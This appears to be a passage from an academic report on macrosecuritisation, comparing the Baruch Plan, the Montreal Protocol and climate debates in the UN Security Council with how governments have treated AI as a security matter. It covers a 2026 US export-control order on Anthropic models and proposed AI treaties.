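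The consultants proposed that an international authority should take over all the dangerous work. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that enriched uranium or made plutonium, and do its own research on explosives so that no cheat could know more than its staff. Countries would keep the safer work, such as making radioactive materials for hospitals, under licence. This would make inspection simple, because any uranium mine or enrichment plant run by anyone else would be illegal, whatever its owner intended.

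The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If a government seized the plants on its soil, other countries would know at once and would have plants of their own with which to respond. The report did not specify a punishment. The seizure itself was meant to be a warning, after which each government would decide what to do.

### Baruch and Gromyko

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the commission that its members had come to choose "between the quick and the dead", a line that *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) uses as its epigraph. Baruch described a growing danger, a last chance and a way out, as the Copenhagen School expects in a securitising move.

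Baruch kept the international authority but added swift and certain punishment for any state that broke the treaty, and insisted that no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. Acheson and Lilienthal thought this was a mistake because, if a great power started building bombs, the others would face the possibility of war whatever the voting rules were. They thought the demand would provoke Moscow without making anyone safer. Baruch replied, in effect, that a law without a penalty was not a law, which sounded reasonable to many Americans.

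Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, responded on 19 June by proposing a different treaty. Governments would promise never to make, keep or use atomic weapons. Any that had stocks, which at the time meant only the United States, would destroy them within three months of the treaty's entry into force.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the dangerous plants? | An international authority | An international authority | Each government |
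| When does the United States give up its bombs? | At a stage to be negotiated | Once the controls and penalties are working | Within three months |
| How would other states notice cheating? | Any dangerous plant outside the authority is a breach | The same, with wider powers of inspection | The first proposal has no inspectors |
| What happens to a state that cheats? | Each government decides for itself | Punishment that no veto can stop | National courts punish offenders, and the veto stays |

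Each government asked the other to take the larger risk first. Under Baruch's plan, foreigners would survey the Soviet Union for uranium while the United States still had bombs and aircraft to drop them. Soviet officials had good reason to fear what the surveyors might tell American target planners. Under Gromyko's plan, Americans would destroy their bombs in return for a promise that nobody could check. On 1 July, while the commission was meeting, the American navy began testing atomic bombs on old warships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

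Baruch pressed for a decision before the end of 1946, when some of the commission's members were due to change. On 30 December the commission adopted a report based on his plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan depended on Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union could veto the report in the Security Council. The talks continued without result until 1948. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb.

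### How atomic knowledge became secret

While Baruch was speaking in New York on behalf of all humanity, Congress was writing a national law on atomic energy. Senator Brien McMahon's bill, introduced in December 1945, would have put atomic energy under civilian control, and its section on information was mainly about sharing it. After the press reported in February 1946 that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had been after atomic secrets, senators rewrote that section as a set of controls on information.

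The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, created a category called "restricted data" that covered the making of atomic weapons, the production of their materials and the use of those materials for power. This information was secret from the moment somebody thought of it, even if no official had classified it, and lawyers later called it "born secret". People who passed it on intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty. Congress also forbade exchanging information on industrial uses with other countries until it was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. This cut off Britain and Canada, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb.

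In effect, the United States offered to share atomic knowledge under a future world authority while making it a crime to share it in the meantime. This was defensible, since a government can want a common rule and still protect itself until one exists. But Soviet officials could also see it as proof that the offer was not serious.

The case fits Sears's theory well. Truman told Baruch that July that America should not throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm. Stalin had put his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, in charge of a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima. Both governments already saw the bomb mainly as a matter of national security when their diplomats began to talk about humanity.

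A better plan might also have failed. David Holloway, a historian who worked with Soviet sources, concluded that Stalin was determined to have a bomb and that American restraint would not have changed his mind. If so, Baruch's insistence on ending the veto made little difference. Critics of Baruch reply that nobody tested Stalin with a proposal that asked both sides for equal sacrifices. The evidence favours Holloway, but it comes from a dictatorship in which few people would have dared to suggest forgoing the bomb to Stalin in writing.

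### Why states kept the bomb

Sears explains why agreement failed at a particular moment. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the European Journal of International Relations, builds on his work to explain why the failure has lasted. Its author summarised the argument in an online post, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*.

When the atomic bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity. Truman was "only half persuaded" and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time most people recognised the danger, armies, alliances and defence doctrines depended on nuclear weapons. This resembles the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before its dangers are clear.

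Nuclear weapons also appear to do some good. Many people believe that the fear of nuclear war prevents ordinary wars between great powers. If so, states have exchanged a frequent disaster for a rare one that would be far worse. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year. A president who serves for four years runs a risk of about 4 per cent and enjoys the benefits throughout, but over a century the risk is about 63 per cent. Each generation might reasonably accept its own small risk, even though the combined risk makes a nuclear war likely.

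The author doubts that voters calculate in this way. In surveys, many Americans and Russians think that a nuclear war could well kill them, but few list it among their country's main problems. They see it as distant and don't think they can change it. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, found something similar among officials, who tend to "eternalise" nuclear weapons and climate change, treating them as permanent within a system built around states, which makes them hard to present as emergencies.

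Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet could produce the same trap. It would reduce the familiar problem of warming each year, but if a war or pandemic stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise very quickly. The best time to agree on a rule is therefore the earliest stage, although few people are frightened enough then to demand one.

### The ozone agreements of 1985 and 1987

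The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and damage crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up to this layer and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden soon restricted most spray cans that used CFCs. Manufacturers objected that the theory was unproven, and it remained so for about ten years.

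In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. Its parties promised to cooperate on research, share information and take appropriate measures. Governments could not agree on limits for CFCs, partly because the European Community, whose factories exported them, wanted weaker rules than the Americans did. But the convention set up a process that let negotiators return to the limits without starting again.

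Two months later, British scientists in Antarctica reported that spring ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. Newspapers and satellite pictures made the "ozone hole" famous. On 16 September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, under which richer countries would freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s.

Alarm over the ozone hole probably gave politicians a reason to hurry, while precaution let them agree before the science was complete. People feared cancer, they could see a picture of the damage, and governments acted within about two years. But when the negotiators met in Montreal, scientists did not yet know why the hole had formed. An expedition was still collecting the measurements that would tie it to chlorine, and its findings came out just after the signing. Richard Benedick, who led the American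 delegation, later wrote that the negotiators had deliberately left the hole out of their discussions because nobody could explain it. They relied on forecasts, and the protocol describes its controls as precautionary measures.

Economic interests also favoured agreement. DuPont, an American company and the world's largest producer of CFCs, began supporting international limits in 1986 and believed it could sell substitutes if regulation made the old gases scarce. American officials estimated that the cancers avoided would be worth far more than the cost of the cuts, even if the United States acted alone. The United States was therefore asking other states to make cuts that it had good reason to make anyway. A state had no similar reason to give up the bomb, which gave it power over rivals.

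The protocol dealt with reluctant countries through rewards and penalties. Parties had to stop importing CFCs, and later products containing them, from countries outside the agreement, so a country that stayed out would lose customers. The Soviet Union won permission to finish factories that were already in its national plan, and signed in December 1987. Poorer countries got ten extra years to make the cuts.

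India and China still refused to join because they expected to need millions of cheap refrigerators and had done little to cause the problem. In London in 1990 the parties created a fund to pay poorer countries the extra cost of switching, with 160 million dollars for the first three years and up to 80 million more if India and China joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Negotiators had also let a two-thirds majority tighten the cuts on substances already covered, in case the original cuts proved too small. Any such change would bind every party without a new round of ratification. The parties used this power as evidence of ozone damage grew, and richer countries ended most production of CFCs by 1996. Every member of the United Nations has now joined the treaty. A 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone above Antarctica would return to its 1980 level in about 2066.

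The agreement to protect the ozone layer fits poorly with the idea that states need to securitise a threat to humanity before they will act. Speakers described a danger to life on Earth, but nobody took emergency powers and the measures were ordinary regulations on chemicals. The case could be called a successful macrosecuritisation, because the great powers agreed, or not a macrosecuritisation at all, because they broke no rules. Either way, US-Soviet rivalry did not prevent agreement, probably because CFCs gave neither side an advantage in a war.

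### Climate change in the Security Council

Campaigners hoped that climate change would follow the same course, and some governments thought a stronger claim might speed it up. In April 2007 Britain used its turn as president of the UN Security Council to hold the Council's first debate on climate change and security. More than fifty delegations took part. The low-lying Pacific states supported the debate, while China and many developing countries objected that the subject should be handled in the General Assembly and under the climate treaty, where every state had a voice.

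Germany organised another debate in July 2011. Marcus Stephen, the president of Nauru, asked the council to appoint a special representative on climate and security. Russia and China resisted, and the members settled for a statement that the effects of climate change might, in the long run, aggravate existing threats to peace. From 2017 the council mentioned climate in resolutions on particular conflicts, beginning with the one around Lake Chad, but it did not adopt wider proposals.

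Ireland and Niger proposed a general resolution in December 2021, with the support of 113 states. It asked the UN to take climate into account when trying to prevent conflicts and asked the secretary-general for a report within two years. It contained no sanctions, emission limits or emergency powers. On 13 December twelve members voted for it, China abstained, India voted against, and Russia vetoed it.

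The Russian ambassador complained that the draft resolution would turn a scientific and economic question into a political one. India's objection was harder to dismiss. Its ambassador argued that the sponsors were moving climate change out of the UN climate talks, where all states decide by consensus and rich states have acknowledged a greater responsibility, and into the Security Council, where a few of the largest emitters have permanent seats. India did not deny the danger of climate change, but it would not accept the Council speaking for all states.

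Supporters answered that droughts were already making the wars in Somalia and the Sahel worse, and that the text took nothing away from the climate treaty. They were right about the text, but fourteen years of debate had produced less than the ordinary climate conferences did in the same period. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country set its own target, which is a serious weakness, but the United States, China, India and Russia all accepted it.

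The security argument also had little effect in domestic politics. In *Emergency measures*, McDonald (2024) found that the leading supporters of the war on terror justified and took exceptional measures against terrorism but made no such case for climate change. Some politicians have even reversed the argument. McLaren and Corry describe rhetoric that presents efforts to cut emissions as the existential threat, because they endanger ways of life that depend on fossil fuels, and calls for extraordinary measures to protect those ways of life. When a policy is justified as a matter of survival, its opponents are likely to claim that their own survival is at stake.

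### Who speaks for humanity?

India's complaint resembles a more general objection to Sears. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, credit him as one of the first to think systematically about how security relates to dangers on this scale, but they distrust his choice of humanity as the referent object. They argue that somebody has to define "humanity", however neutral the word sounds, and that those who did so in the past often left out people whom they called savages. The word also hides large differences in who causes a danger and who suffers from it. A security policy for humanity might serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

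Hobson and Corry draw on Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who supported the Nazis and who held that the sovereign is whoever decides when an emergency exists. If security is extended to the whole planet, someone must decide for the planet when an emergency exists, and in practice that would be the states and experts who are already powerful. Hobson and Corry also doubt that the idea of security can be extended so easily. It grew out of the national security institutions of the 1940s, and it may bring with it the habit of looking for an enemy and the assumption that some state must be in charge.

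Hobson and Corry also worry that Sears treats risks as if they were threats, although Corry's earlier work on riskification had separated the two. If governments took emergency measures against every condition that might one day allow a catastrophe, the emergency would never end. Their example is a 2019 article in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered worldwide surveillance as a protection against people who might invent a cheap means of mass destruction. Bostrom also discussed the dangers of surveillance and did not recommend it, but the example shows how much a risk to everyone could be used to justify.

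Sears accepted part of this criticism before it was published. In a message that Belfield quotes, he wrote that his work was "guilty of papering-over difference" and that different communities might put different threats first. His theory also offers an answer, because it calls for the great powers to agree on a danger, and a state that simply declared itself humanity's protector would not meet that condition. A state would also find it hard to invent enemies of humanity if the threat were a thing, such as a pathogen, that would kill its own citizens too.

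The Baruch Plan gives some support to both sides. Baruch spoke for humanity, but his country was to keep its bombs until a stage it considered safe, and the ten votes for his plan came mostly from countries friendly to the United States. To Soviet diplomats, the plan looked very much like one power's interests presented as everyone's. But it would also have taken mines and factories away from the United States, which a state seeking domination would be unlikely to propose. A useful test of such appeals is what the speaker's own country would have to give up, and when. The Montreal Protocol does better on this test because the richest producers made cuts first and paid part of the others' costs.

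Lewis-Jones, who works with Sears's ideas, thinks that existential security can succeed only if states come to see it as part of their own national security. This view gives up some of the moral force of the appeal to humanity, and it describes the ozone agreements fairly well. In his unpublished paper *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival*, he still considers a world body with a monopoly on nuclear force, which Hobson and Corry would see as exactly the danger. He also mentions a smaller precedent, the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, in which Mexico and its neighbours agreed to keep Latin America free of nuclear weapons after the Cuban missile crisis had brought nuclear war close to their region. All five recognised nuclear powers later promised to respect the zone.

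Weaker states can also make a claim on everyone's behalf without asking for emergency powers. After the 2021 veto, Vanuatu, a Pacific country of about 300,000 people, led a campaign for the General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice what international law requires of states on climate change. The assembly agreed without a vote in March 2023. In its 2025 opinion, the court found that the existing duty to prevent significant harm applies to every state, including Vanuatu.

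## How has AI been treated as a national security matter?

Warnings about AI take both forms Sears described. Some people say it endangers everyone, and others that it will let a rival nation get ahead. Sears concluded that the great powers had not agreed to treat AI as a threat to humanity. They may still have securitised it as a threat to their own nations. Researchers have mostly looked for evidence by counting words in official documents, which can show how governments talk about AI but not whether anyone was persuaded.

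### How American documents describe AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells collected 25 texts about AI from American government bodies, from scientists and policy groups, and from the media, mainly CNN and The New York Times. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "threat", "adversary" and "regulation". They applied the code "security" 1,367 times and "risk" 1,135 times, but "threat" only 383 times and "adversary" 255 times. "Regulation" occurred with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" seven times and with "adversary" once, whereas "militarisation" occurred with "adversary" 18 times. Writers tended to link adversaries with militarisation and regulation with risk, much as Corry's theory predicts.

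The sharpest contrast is between the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise it and the president, and President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023. In the commission's report, 10.67 per cent of the labels concerned militarisation and 3.34 per cent regulation. In the order, the shares were 1.60 and 20.32 per cent. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that each institution's mandate explains the difference, and it does in part, because a national security commission was always likely to write about military matters. They also consider whether the president's politics matter, since most of the threat-based texts date from Donald Trump's first term, but they call the evidence inconclusive because some of Trump's orders used the language of risk.

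The language of an order can also differ from its legal basis. Biden's order was worded in terms of managing risk, but it relied on the Defense Production Act to make companies report on their largest AI training runs. That act is a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells regard such reporting duties as normal politics, because drug companies and aircraft makers have similar ones.

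Outside government, most of the scientists and technical groups described AI as a danger to humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, which compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as threat-based macrosecuritisation. They classify the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, as risk-based because these warned of catastrophe but asked for research and international rules. A few texts instead described China as a threat to the United States.

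### The word "safety" in Washington, Brussels and Beijing

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared American, European and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025. A computer moved a window of 15 words through each set of texts and recorded which terms fell inside it together. They scored each pair of terms with a standard measure, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

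NPMI(x, y) = ln[ p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y)) ] ÷ −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain the word x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. The score is 0 if the two words occur together no more often than expected by chance, and 1 if they always occur together.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words closest to "safety", with scores | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | Stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23) |
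| Term with the most links | High risk | Risk | *Anquan*, which means both safety and security |
| Most influential terms in the network | Procedures for certifying products | Education, employment, finance | Generated content and its labelling |
| What AI is, in Guo and Zhang's interpretation | A product to certify | A system to make reliable | Infrastructure to keep stable |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words for different things, so an agreement on "AI safety" may hide differences in what the parties mean by the term. They call this structural incommensurability and think it obstructs coordination even between governments that sincerely want it.

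Some of the numbers are too small to support such a strong conclusion. In the American texts, "safety" occurs in 280 windows of text, "robustness" in 15, and both words together in 14. The published score implies about 2,000 windows in total, so chance alone would have put the two words together in about two. But the windows overlap, and a word used only once falls inside 15 of them. "Robustness" therefore probably appeared only once, and the main finding about American safety may rest on one sentence. The European link between safety and health is much better supported, since "health" occurs in 975 windows.

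Governments with different ideas of safety can also agree on a rule about a specific act. In 1963, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere despite their many disagreements.

Guo and Zhang assume that all three governments have securitised AI, which is doubtful for Europe. The EU passed its AI Act through the ordinary legislative procedure and modelled much of it on product safety law. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so Europe's main AI law mostly does not cover security policy.

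### China's mobilisation

The case that AI has been securitised is stronger for China. Jinghan Zeng argued in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) that the central government presented AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. In a July 2017 plan, the government set a goal for China to lead the world in AI by 2030 and described the technology as important to national security. Zeng traces this language to historical anxiety about technological backwardness, the Communist Party's concern for its own rule, and rivalry with other great powers.

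China had a securitising actor, a referent object and an audience that responded, with provinces and cities writing their own AI plans and offering companies money. But local officials had other reasons to join in, including subsidies and promotion, so their plans do not prove that they believed in the danger. Extraordinary measures are harder to identify, because the government mainly gave AI priority and funding, and a one-party state has fewer rules to suspend.

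Zeng also warned that the security argument could be self-defeating. It helped persuade people in China but could push China towards an inward-looking technological nationalism that would harm innovation and the country's ambition to lead.

### Two institutes change their names

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference in February that the British institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and set up a team with the interior ministry on criminal misuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said its work would not change.

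In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, which is close to an argument for desecuritisation. But he also told the centre to test AI for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and to examine foreign adversaries' systems for hidden vulnerabilities. In September the centre published an unfavourable assessment of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

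Neither change was a securitisation in the Copenhagen School's sense. Both institutes still relied on voluntary agreements with companies, and neither minister asked for emergency powers, so nobody had to accept or reject such a request. Bigo's account of security as routine professional work fits better, since the new names and tasks moved AI testing closer to police and intelligence agencies without public argument about an emergency.

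### The export-control order of June 2026

A year later Lutnick went much further. The American company Anthropic had developed Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and had restricted access to it. On 9 June 2026 the company released Fable 5, a version with safeguards meant to block that ability. On 12 June it received a letter from Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards.

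The letter covered exports to every country. It also covered "deemed exports", in which someone gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, so it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not comply by excluding only foreigners, so it switched off both models for everyone. Ten days earlier, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*, President Trump had signed an order letting companies volunteer their models for security checks before release.

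In his letter to Anthropic, Lutnick described a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the company's models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A Bloomberg report in the same newspaper, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, found that the letter gave no basis for the restrictions beyond citing the relevant laws.

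Officials told Anthropic that someone had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported for CNN that Amazon had found it. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could find. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that an unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Outsiders could not judge between these accounts because, as the legal analysis site Just Security noted, the government had released neither the order nor its reasons.

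### Did the order break the normal rules?

Lutnick relied on an existing law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and a familiar kind of instrument. Just Security points out that the Commerce Department regularly sends American companies private letters telling them they need a licence to sell certain computer chips to China. However, Lutnick's action was the first known American use of export controls against a particular advanced AI model, according to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

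Lawyers disagreed about whether the law allowed the order. Users of Fable send questions over the internet and receive answers, while the model stays on the company's computers. Export-control experts told Reuters that the rules do not cover this kind of remote access, and an essay in the Harvard Law Review argued that the order did not fit the Commerce Department's definitions well. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible but the facts murky. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the department had not consulted other agencies and did not have to. The government had therefore stretched the rules and skipped the safeguard of consulting other agencies, but it had not openly suspended the rules.

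### The audience for the order

Lutnick did not need to persuade the public, because Congress had granted the power eight years earlier. In Balzacq's terms, Congress was the enabling audience and had already consented, although its members had probably not imagined this use of the power. Anthropic obeyed under threat of prosecution, so its compliance does not show that it accepted the reasons for the order.

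Other relevant audiences were mostly hostile to the restrictions. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (iTnews) reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick to lift them. Tech Jacks Solutions reported that a group of House members from both parties wrote to demand a legal justification. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who found it "cartoonish" that the government favoured selling advanced chips to China but would bar Britain from using American models.

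Yet Anthropic had helped make the case for the order. It had told the public that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus said that a company that describes its product as a munition will eventually meet a government that believes it. Anthropic also agreed that government should be able to block unsafe releases if it used a transparent process set out in law. The company and the government disagreed more about evidence and procedure than about whether AI could be a security matter.

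Some observers suspected a different motive for the June order. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk, a label it normally applies to contractors linked to foreign adversaries, according to News Ghana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models* (2026). If the June order continued that quarrel, security was a pretext. However, the White House also asked OpenAI, a competitor, to limit the release of its next model to government-approved partners. Both explanations can be partly true, and they are hard to separate because the letter is unpublished.

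The order lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick let selected "trusted partners", including large American companies and government agencies, use Mythos (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In return, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Officials took most of a decade to retreat from their controls on encryption, but here they moved to negotiated supervision within three weeks.

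| Element of securitisation | British institute, 2025 | American institute, 2025 | Export-control order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the claim? | Kyle, at a public conference | Lutnick, in a public statement | Lutnick, in a private letter |
| Whom or what did they want to protect? | British citizens and institutions | National security and American innovation | National security |
| What did they call dangerous? | Criminals and hostile users of AI | Adversaries' AI systems, and excessive regulation | Foreign military intelligence |
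| Did they take an extraordinary measure? | No | No | Partly, by using an old power in a new way |
| Did the audience accept it? | They asked for no special power | They asked for no special power | The company complied, but many experts and some legislators objected |

The order was a securitising move with most of the usual parts but weak public support. According to iTnews, a person close to Anthropic said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, so officials already had some say over the company's models. The agreement that ended the controls also covers future models.

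### The dispute over "Situational Awareness"

Two years before the order, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would have to take control of advanced AI. He had worked at OpenAI and later founded an investment firm. He predicted that AI able to do an AI researcher's work could arrive by about 2027 and would then speed up its own development, leading to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thought superintelligence could give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons.

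Aschenbrenner feared most that China would steal the models at the critical moment. He expected the American government to run the work as a secret national project. He summed up his position in three claims: "superintelligence is a matter of national security", America must lead, and it must not mishandle the work.

Critics who used Sears's theory replied that the essay was an attempt at national securitisation. By one count, it mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times. It uses the word "existential" seven times, three about a race with China and only one clearly about the danger of AI to humanity. The critics argued that such a forecast can help bring about what it predicts, because officials who believe a race is inevitable will start racing. They cited the example of atomic energy. After 1945, the scientists who favoured international control lost their influence once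 the bomb became a national security matter.

They also doubted that a government would ever use a lead in AI to slow down. The United States continued the Manhattan Project after it learned that Germany had no bomb, and in the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, a "missile gap" that did not exist. They added that if superintelligence really could defeat nuclear deterrence, a rival might attack before anyone finished building it.

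The critics found Aschenbrenner's dismissal of a pause especially weak, since he said little more than that pausing was clearly not the way. His own forecast implied that only a few governments or companies could afford the necessary computers, so a pause would involve few parties and might be easier to arrange than he assumed.

Aschenbrenner's defenders answered that he did take the danger of uncontrolled AI seriously. He thought that researchers could learn to control it, perhaps within months, if the leading country could stop racing for that long, which would require a lead of a year or two rather than a month or two. Much of the dispute depends on this technical judgement, because a short lead would help very little if the problem takes decades to solve.

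Defenders also answered that the critics had relied on Sears's definition of failure, which makes the argument partly circular. The critic who had used the definition conceded that it was poorly worded but maintained that the historical cases supported the claim. Other defenders asked what the alternative was. Neither a pause nor a common policy for humanity seemed politically likely, they argued, and security officials might be the only people able to persuade a sceptical administration. The critics replied that governments could still use ordinary politics to require tests, publish standards and protect models from theft.

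Aschenbrenner also proposed that, once it was clear the United States would win the AI race, it should offer China shared benefits in return for limits on the spread of the technology. This resembles the Baruch Plan of 1946, which the Soviet Union refused. China would have more reason to accept if it believed it had already lost, but it would also have strong reason to avoid ending up in that position.

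### When national measures protect other countries

Even if the critics are right, a national security measure can benefit other countries. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that the effect on other countries depends less on whom a government wants to protect than on which danger it fears and what it does about it. Suppose a government worries that terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen, so it makes its companies remove that ability from their models. It acts to protect its own citizens, but other countries benefit too because an epidemic would cross borders. Buzan and Wæver call this a positive link between the national and the global level.

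A measure aimed at a rival can have the same effect. If the United States forces companies to guard their models against Chinese spies, criminals and terrorists will also find them harder to steal. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think states may even need to act domestically first, because a government can direct its own agencies more easily than it can open talks with many other governments. Their example is Nixon, who renounced biological weapons on the basis of American interests before the 1972 treaty.

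Nixon's decision is good evidence that a national decision can lead to a common rule, but it restricted the United States itself, whereas the order of June 2026 restricted foreigners. Lutnick relaxed the order first for American companies and agencies. Some of what Anthropic promised in return, such as finding security risks in its models, may still protect users in every country. But Anthropic said that people who defend computer systems use the abilities in question every day, and foreign defenders lost the two models along with foreign attackers.

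Controls on software are also difficult to enforce. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that export controls work only where officials can watch a physical bottleneck, as they can with individually numbered machines. A stolen model is a file that anyone can copy. This is a reason to protect models before they are stolen. That duty would fall on companies at home, so it is closer to the kind of rule that other states could also adopt.

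### When national measures feed a race

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also describe a negative link, in which states see each other as the danger. Each state then adopts AI in its armed forces, spends more and takes less care, and agreement becomes harder. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that could match people across most kinds of work. In the worst case, a state that expects to lose such a race might attack its rival's data centres.

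Racing to develop AI can also weaken a country. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that the supposed race with China has become an excuse for putting unreliable AI into weapons and essential services, where an enemy could exploit its flaws. They contrast this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later studied the risks of nuclear power. Starr suggested that a nuclear power station should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. He also thought that in a democracy engineers should measure a risk and society should decide whether to tolerate it. Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that if Americans could set strict limits during a real nuclear arms race, they can do so for AI.

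Their history of the Cold War is too favourable. Starr was writing about civilian power stations, but at Hanford in Washington State, the government made plutonium for bombs and for years released radioactive material without telling the people who lived nearby. This weakens the claim that the arms race left safety standards intact, but it supports the warning about AI, because standards fell furthest where secrecy kept outsiders from examining the work.

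Nobody has measured how much of today's competition in AI comes from security fears. Without those fears, companies would still compete for customers and investors would still fund larger models. The June order may have slowed development, which Ball thought might please people who fear AI's dangers. But the critic Gary Marcus expected it to drive Chinese-born researchers home from American laboratories, strengthening China, the rival it was meant to hold back. The United States and China still agreed to a dialogue on AI that September.

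## Which preventive agreements on AI exist or are proposed?

In early December 2026, no treaty devoted to AI was in force. Governments had signed one such treaty, created a scientific panel and a discussion forum at the United Nations, called for common rules, and agreed on a dialogue between the United States and China. Researchers and campaigners had proposed much stricter treaties, which no government had adopted.

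| Measure | Who takes part | Is it binding? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI | 20 states and the European Union have signed | Yes, for states that ratify it, once it is in force | One of the five ratifications it needs, as of late October |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | UN members | No | Both can advise but not make rules |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 22 leaders from 20 countries and the EU at its launch | No | A request to companies, governments and the UN |
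| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Two governments | No | No public definition of an incident |
| Draft agreement to halt superintelligence | No government | It would be | A proposal |
| Conditional AI safety treaty | No government | It would be | A proposal |

### A treaty waiting for ratifications

The Council of Europe, which also produced the Oviedo Convention on biomedicine, opened its convention on AI for signature in Vilnius in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The parties promise to keep activities throughout an AI system's life consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay have signed.

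If a city buys software that scores applications for housing benefit, Article 16 requires the state to have and apply measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks for as long as the city uses the software. These measures should be stricter when the harm is more severe and likely. Where appropriate, the state must require tests before the first use and after any significant change. Rejected applicants must be able to complain to an authority and have enough information to contest the decision. Corry would call this riskification, because the measures address the conditions in which software does harm rather than a particular culprit.

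Public bodies, and companies acting for them, must follow these rules. Each party to the convention must declare whether it will apply the same rules to all other companies or take "other appropriate measures". According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway chose to apply the same rules and Ukraine chose other measures, while the European Union will rely mainly on its AI Act.

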